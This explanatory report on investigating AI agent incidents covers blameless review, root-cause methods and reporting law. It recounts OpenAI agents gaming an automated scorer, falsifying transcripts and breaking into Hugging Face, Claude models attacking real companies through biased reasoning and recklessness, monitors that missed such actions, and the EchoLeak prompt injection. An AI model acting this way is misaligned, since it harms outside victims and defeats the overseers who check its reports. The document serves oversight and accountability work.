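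Google presents the reply as a way to limit damage, and it protects whoever the vice-president was about to blame. But the question was fair, and answering with "we" makes it easy to leave out who had the power to act. In the case of the medicines, an honest answer would name the head of product and the chief executive. Blameless reviews can favour senior people because a junior engineer's commands appear in the technical timeline, while a manager's budgets and deadlines often do not.

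Reviewers can partly solve this by naming roles and decisions without judging anyone. For example, a blameless report can state as fact that the head of product refused four delays.

Just culture is a position between blaming people and ruling out blame. Reason described it in 1997, and David Marx developed a version for hospitals in 2001. After an honest mistake, the organisation supports the person and improves the system. If someone has a risky habit, such as skipping a check that everyone else skips, it coaches them and removes whatever rewards the habit. It punishes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. The outcome should not affect its response. A common check is whether other people with the same training and information would have done the same.

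Most release managers would probably have approved the update about medicines, so punishing this manager would achieve little. Refusing four requests for a delay without asking about the testers' concerns looks more like a risky habit, which the bonuses encouraged. If somebody had deleted the testers' comments to protect the launch date, that would have been reckless, and withholding the person's name from the review would be hard to defend.

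Someone has to decide what counts as reckless, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who decides matters more than where they draw the line. Managers may judge engineers reckless but see other managers' errors as honest mistakes. They may also be harsher when the harm is severe, as anaesthetists were when they rated the same care as less appropriate if the injury was permanent. It would be fairer to give the decision to people outside the managers' control, apply the same test to executives, and keep the process separate from the technical review so that people can still speak freely there.

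### Recommendations that last

A good explanation of an incident can still lead to a weak recommendation. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, ranks recommendations largely by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. It rates training, warnings and new written policies as weak, and checklists, extra staff and many software changes as intermediate. Strong recommendations make a mistake difficult or impossible, or involve leaders directly. For example, many hospitals removed concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, from their wards, so a patient's life no longer depended on a nurse reading a label correctly.

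Google likewise considers changing systems and processes more reliable than trying to change people's behaviour. Few studies have compared strong and weak recommendations directly, so the ranking rests mostly on reasoning, though convincing, about how people work. Suppose approvers overlook a tester's objection 20 per cent of the time, and training halves this to 10 per cent. If a third of the approvers leave each year and nobody trains their replacements, the rate rises to almost 16 per cent after two years. An approval page that blocks the release until somebody answers the objection works the same way for new staff.

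Changes in authority can also last because they don't depend on staff remembering the incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff could let the run continue because nothing required them to stop it. The company's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applies even to new employees who have never heard of the Hugging Face breach.

Staff can still find ways around a strong change. If the approval page accepts any answer, people in a hurry will soon just type "noted". The company could require the head of testing to accept the answer, which combines the change in design with a change in authority. It could then have a tester enter a serious objection to a harmless practice release and see whether anyone ships the release anyway.

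## Investigating what an AI agent did and why

Investigators can ask an AI agent why it acted as it did, as they would ask a person, and test it as engineers test the parts of a failed machine. Its transcript shows what it read, wrote and did, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. They can also go back to a point in the transcript, change one thing, and let the model continue from there many times, which isn't possible with a person.

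An agent's written reasons may not be the real causes of its actions, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently. Large incidents also produce far more text than people can read.

### Causes to consider and records to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to supervision and company policy. The paper sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data.

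| Type of cause | What it covers | In the Copilot case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | The software did not filter out the hidden instructions or block the reply |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent comes across | The email reached an inbox that Copilot could read |
| Cognitive | Errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | Copilot took the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway |

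"Cognitive" here describes observable mistakes, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks like a person. The two possibilities in the last row probably need different remedies, but public information doesn't show which is right. To tell, investigators would need Copilot's written reasoning. Public incident databases usually lack such records because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

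Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. Developers should also record the model's exact version, its settings, and any recent changes to its training. For each tool, they should record how the agent got access, what it tried to do, and what errors occurred. A published report could include a redacted log, and investigators could ask for the rest. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to run the same version of the model themselves.

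Privacy and storage costs limit how long a company can keep records. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if they had broken its rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar default, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Records of evaluations should also be kept longer. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in a test in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August, so a 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence.

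### METR's proposal

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that AI companies log every incident in which an agent misbehaves and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

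METR wants investigators to establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, whether it worked with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. That last question matters most after a near miss, when the limited damage may be weak evidence of the model's tendencies. The investigators should then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's remedy would remove it.

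To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR would also like companies to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts.

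### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out a narrower inquiry of this kind at OpenAI. Three people spent six days there, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, studying the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

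Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and they average about three-quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read one transcript of 2 million tokens. If all 1,300 were that long, reading them would take about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which took about $400,000 of computing. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked as much of it as they could.

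Early reports had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag, which it was supposed to get by exploiting a particular weakness. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the weaknesses. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained any other way.

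Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says some agents also wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computers they could share.

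The agents' motive affects which precautions look like missed opportunities. A reviewer who thought the agents only wanted answers might recommend storing the answers more securely, but that would have done little to stop agents that were trying to fool a scorer. Stricter instructions might not have been enough either. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

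### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained signs of this. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test, which is only mildly reassuring because they would have been less likely to notice a subtle one. They saw no agent succeed in changing its transcript after the fact, but couldn't rule it out. They were also missing a little under a tenth of the agents' message board activity, partly because computers had been reset.

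According to Greenblatt, the agents wanted to mislead the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a falsified record can mislead an investigator even if the agent only meant to fool the scorer. The agents showed no interest in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it, and this made the reasoning unusually good evidence about their motives. It might become worse evidence if models learn that investigators read it.

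Relying on AI readers created further problems. One reader left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

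About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part. They did not catch it lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had lied. Future investigators could also have a model from another company read the transcripts. They could plant known cases of misconduct in the transcripts and count how many each model finds.

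The findings are strongest on what the agents did and said to one another, because the investigators could check messages and transcripts against each other. They are weaker on how common each motive was, since those estimates depended more on the AI readers' judgment. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which was half of what METR had proposed to investigate. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

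### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic had the models involved in its own incidents and could rerun them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

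| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside system | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | It ran out of time |
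| Internal research model | Lost its target and broke into unrelated systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same firm, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies as Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did.

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic had read the models' reasoning, in which the models often wrote that the systems they had reached were part of a simulation. The company was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

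On 31 August, Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm, as well as poor operational security. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain that case.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer analysis that named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, or continuing with a task even when it could cause harm. The company admitted that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what the models had written.

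Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its hacking tests. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but AI reviewers can miss a case when they accept the agent's own account. In a test on the Mythos 5 transcript, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it did not.

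The fourth incident was also an earlier missed chance, since it happened in January and the others began in April. When the early Opus 4.6 lost its target, it tried to abandon its task, but a software fault prevented it, and it tried seven more times. An alert for failed attempts to quit could have led somebody to the transcript, and then to the open internet connection, before the other incidents. Such an alert would probably have taken little work to set up. Anthropic has not said whether anybody had a reason to set one up before January.

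### What the altered reruns showed

To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited the last part, and had the model continue from there many times. When a rerun lasted more than one step, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside computers. Anthropic then counted how often the model still did something harmful.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. When they changed nothing, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, this rose to 88 per cent. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. If it had only been confused about where it was, the stronger evidence should have made it more careful. It abandoned its original route to publishing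 the package only when a message stated outright that the computer was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of individual actions from the transcript and judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 per cent of its actions. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once committed to a plan.

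Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a record of the company's internet registration only reduced the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice forbidding access reduced the share to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was just reading data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

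The reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model at the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100. But if its decisions depended on one another, it might have carried on indefinitely.

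Anthropic also questioned the models partway through their transcripts. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when researchers told it the answer was private. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission 75 per cent of the time, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted it. Answers that change this easily are poor evidence of what a model believed. Tools for reading the models' internal activity gave hints of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

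The new explanation is better supported than the old one but doesn't replace it entirely. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The incidents would not have happened without both the open connection and the models' behaviour, and the July report gave too much weight to the connection. Anthropic did not find out why Mythos 5 was so prone to biased reasoning. Anthropic saw milder examples during training, but they did not become more common as training went on.

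METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, was for eight weeks with an option to extend. It is unclear whether METR has reported its findings.

### Using a rerun to judge a missed chance

Reruns can help investigators estimate the chance of harm with and without a precaution. The internal research model's incident began when its target shut down after 24 hours. In reruns where Anthropic gave the model a way to end the task without a penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. A working way to quit therefore looks like a simple precaution that would probably have prevented that incident. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, which suggests that a working way to quit would have helped in its incident too.

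One rerun tells an investigator very little, because a model's output is partly random and the same text can produce different responses. Even a set of reruns with no harmful results can leave some doubt. Anthropic's percentages for Opus 4.7 would fit 48 reruns of each version. If there were that many, and they were independent, the model could still have attacked up to about 6 per cent of the time despite the operator's instruction. More reruns give investigators a better estimate of how likely an outcome was, but can't establish what would have happened on the day.

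The point where a rerun starts also matters. In July Anthropic suggested that the models would probably not have gone online if its prompt had explained which systems were off limits. Later reruns make this less certain for Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The full run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule in the opening prompt might have lost its effect, or it might have kept the model from straying from the task in the first place. Only reruns from the beginning could settle this.

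Rerunning the agent from the beginning usually requires building a simulation, which the model may recognise. METR (2026) calls this evaluation awareness. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR had recommended that the company investigate it more deeply. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

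This makes the real risk hard to estimate. Suppose a model never attacks when it thinks a system is real, but attacks 60 per cent of the time when it thinks the system is simulated. If it recognises 55 per cent of test runs as simulations, it will attack in 33 per cent of all test runs. If it mistakes the real internet for a simulation only 10 per cent of the time, it will attack there in 6 per cent of runs. But a model can also behave better in a test because it suspects somebody is watching, which would make it look too safe.

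An incident involving many agents is even harder to repeat. To rerun the Hugging Face attack properly, OpenAI would have to bring back the deactivated model, rebuild the package server and run hundreds of agents that could influence one another. Anthropic tried a much simpler version, with one agent at a time and a message board that already contained notes on how to attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs. None of Anthropic's production models did, but that does not show they would be safe in a group.

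Reruns also don't show what people would have done. They might show how OpenAI's agents would have behaved if staff had closed the message board on 27 June, but not whether staff would have closed it if somebody had explained what it was for. To find that out, investigators still have to interview the staff and read what they wrote at the time.

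## Who investigates, and who must be told

Investigators can interview a company's staff and read their messages only if the company agrees or the law gives them the right to do so. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed themselves and invited a few outsiders to examine some of their work on agreed terms. When an airliner crashes, a public body investigates and does not need the airline's consent.

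### Insiders, guests and public investigators

| | The company reviews itself | Invited outsiders | A public body with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The company | The company | The public body, or the law |
| What investigators can see | Whatever the company kept | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever they can legally demand |
| Who controls what the public reads | The company | Usually both sides | The public body, within limits on secrets |

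A company's own reviewers can start at once and know its systems, but they work for the people whose decisions they are judging. OpenAI, for example, has not explained what happened to the warning of 26 May. California's lawsuit may produce an answer, but lawsuits mainly determine who is liable and can take years.

Invited outsiders can find problems that insiders missed. METR and Redwood Research, who studied the agents' behaviour in the breach, also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

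OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary and learned much less from the exercise. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The company that invites outside investigators also helps decide what they look at. Commenters on the Hugging Face inquiry complained that it covered only 7 to 13 July. That leaves out three of OpenAI's four chances to stop the breach, those on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press the company too hard.

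### How aviation does it

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately of an accident or of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. They must also preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board's investigators can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

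The NTSB cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. Congress separated the board from that department in the mid-1970s because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. In lawsuits for damages, courts cannot admit the board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

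The manufacturer and the airline usually join the investigation, since they know the aircraft best. They may send engineers and pilots but not lawyers or insurers. Critics have long worried that this gives companies too much influence, but the board writes the final report.

In aviation, reports of near misses go to a different body from the one that investigates accidents. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew mistook permission to approach for permission to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

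The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and analysts remove the names before adding them to a public database. When the FAA finds that someone broke a rule, it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person filed a report within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

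The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They can reveal that a mistake happens, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know, but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody checks most of the reports.

Several of these features would suit AI. A law could require developers to preserve transcripts and model weights, as airlines preserve flight recorders, and could give investigators the right to run the model. It could also keep investigation separate from punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, likewise considers how reporting systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies.

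A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent's escape may be visible only in the developer's own logs. An AI accident board would therefore depend on companies to notice incidents and admit to them. Removing names would also protect reporters less than it does in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have flown a given approach, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. Confidential reporting would probably work better for individual employees who write to a trusted body that publishes only general lessons.

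### What the law required after the Hugging Face breach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

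- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

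California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. That seems clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach came closest to meeting the rule on deception, because some agents made their transcripts show false commands. But they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the state would also have had to find a greater risk of catastrophe. In November California sued OpenAI over the same breach, so the state can sue over an incident even when the company did not have to report it.

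The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a company's model, and asks for a root cause analysis.

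OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, nor must developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it does not have to after an incident. OpenAI can therefore meet its reporting duty with its own account of what went wrong.

American federal rules are less settled. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer reports. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Such a demand is weaker than a statute that defines an incident and sets a penalty. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to the LessWrong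 post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. The table pairs each with a 2026 case that shows why it might matter, though GovAI did not make most of the pairings.

| Recommendation | Relevant case |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May without any apparent damage |
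| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The main model in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release |
| Require independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood needed an invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
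| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found an incident from January only in August |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI faces a lawsuit over warnings it allegedly ignored |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents escaped again in September |

Reporting near misses would do most to reveal missed safety opportunities, because it would include events that occurred before anybody was harmed. It is also the hardest recommendation to define. If every company had to write a full report on every blocked network request, officials would soon receive more than they could read. It would be more practical to require a short form for most near misses and a full investigation for the worst.

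Some reports should also come from people outside the developer. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. CSET, the research centre that published the paper, counts journalists and watchdogs as part of the public in its summary. Outside reports matter when a developer has not noticed its own incident. For example, OpenAI had not noticed its incident when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

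### What the federal guidance asks for

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers some of the same topics but is not legally binding. After an incident, it recommends that a company preserve the model's weights, copies saved during training, the test environment and the network logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. National Law Review adds that the company should keep a record of actions that its controls rejected, which could show how often an agent tried to escape before it succeeded. Logs should have timestamps, resist tampering, and let investigators reconstruct what each agent did and wrote.

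People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis, to guard against some of the problems METR and Redwood had with their AI readers. Keeping a model's weights does little to help investigators if they cannot run the model, as in the METR and Redwood inquiry.

The guidance calls for a root cause analysis and an after-action report. Before restarting, the company should check that its controls work and would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should also record its decision to restart and the risk it is accepting. If OpenAI had done this on 7 July, reviewers could now see what its leaders believed at the time.

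The agencies recommend that a company notify anyone whose systems its AI agents compromised, even if the agents only used those systems to reach another target, and give them timelines and transcripts. They also invite companies to send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. All ten practices are voluntary, but companies must still obey any reporting laws that apply to them.

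The guidance asks AI developers to notify victims, but victims cannot enforce a voluntary practice. It also offers little help to a company that finds somebody else's agent in its systems. The Mitiga executive's complaint in TechRadar that the guidance is written for developers and neglects their victims is therefore only slightly overstated. Though voluntary, the guidance may gain some force because the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect its practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably.

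### When the clock starts

A deadline for reporting an incident can run from the day it happened or the day somebody noticed it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why the choice matters. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms.

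Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. Detection took 72 days and notification another 9. The police combined the two periods when they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The delay did little damage because a spam filter had stopped the tip before it reached investigators, but Anthropic could not have known that before it found the tip.

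California's 15-day deadline would not have applied, because nobody was hurt. The deadline runs from discovery, so if it had applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare. If it ran from the event, it would have expired on 2 August, eight weeks before Anthropic knew of the tip. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but a deadline that starts at discovery gives it no reason to look harder. Lawmakers could keep that deadline and add a separate duty to monitor agents and search old transcripts. Every report should also give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report itself.

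Anthropic may have needed some of the nine days after discovery to confirm what had happened and look for similar cases. But a short message telling the police that the tip was false would have taken minutes, and the company could have sent the details later.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, but the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the finished model does not cover.

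Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. The delay is sensible for security flaws, which attackers could use before they are fixed, but there is less reason for it when the finding is about a bad decision.

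On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
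| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

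Critics said OpenAI had broken its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the breach. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors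 examine.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. One of its managers said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. CNA notes that AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to their rivals.

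The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could not read Slack or speak freely to colleagues would find it hard to do the job. But the terms are better in one respect than those of the summer's monitoring review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. According to TheZvi, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable.

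These assessments may reveal a lot about OpenAI's models, but they are poorly suited to finding missed safety opportunities. TheZvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Assessors who cannot read staff messages or speak freely to employees could examine every transcript and still not learn that someone had ignored a warning.

### Legal protection for candid reports

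Candid incident reports carry the same legal risk as decision logs because, as Hoefer notes, they could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Lawyers writing in National Law Review already advise companies to prepare after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep such documents out of court. A company that follows this advice may be reluctant to show the report to anyone who could learn from it.

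A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from some consequences if they meet certain conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A rough calculation shows why the two belong together. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits. If the company stays silent, the incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming out anyway, in which case the company pays the $10 million plus a penalty for hiding it. Silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty is above $40 million. If a safe harbour halved the cost of reporting, a penalty above $15 million would be enough. Without a safe harbour, raising the chance of discovery to 50 per cent would lower the threshold to $10 million. California's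 maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation.

The main objection is that protecting a company's candid reports would hurt victims. If Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's report in court, it might struggle to prove what OpenAI knew, because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence. Under a broad safe harbour, a company could also ignore a warning, let the harm happen, file an honest report and escape liability, which would weaken its reason to act on the next warning.

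Aviation is a weaker precedent for broad protection than its admirers sometimes suggest. NASA's system protects individuals who made inadvertent mistakes, and the waiver does not apply after an accident. The rule on NTSB reports keeps the board's conclusions out of court but leaves the facts available. Neither rule excuses an airline that knew about a danger and ignored it.

A narrower safe harbour for AI could work in a similar way. Courts could refuse to admit the report itself while still letting victims obtain the original alerts, messages and transcripts. Protection could be strongest for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate, and for employees who report their own mistakes. It should not cover a company that reports late, leaves out important facts or has knowingly ignored a serious warning. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, because investigators could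 learn from a report where to look, but stricter penalties for concealment could partly offset that.

This might not produce more candid reports, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. Auditors could judge the pilot by searching a random sample of transcripts from before and after the protection began, then comparing how many of the incidents they found had been reported by the company in each period, and how fully.

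## Decisions that cannot be undone, and the value of waiting

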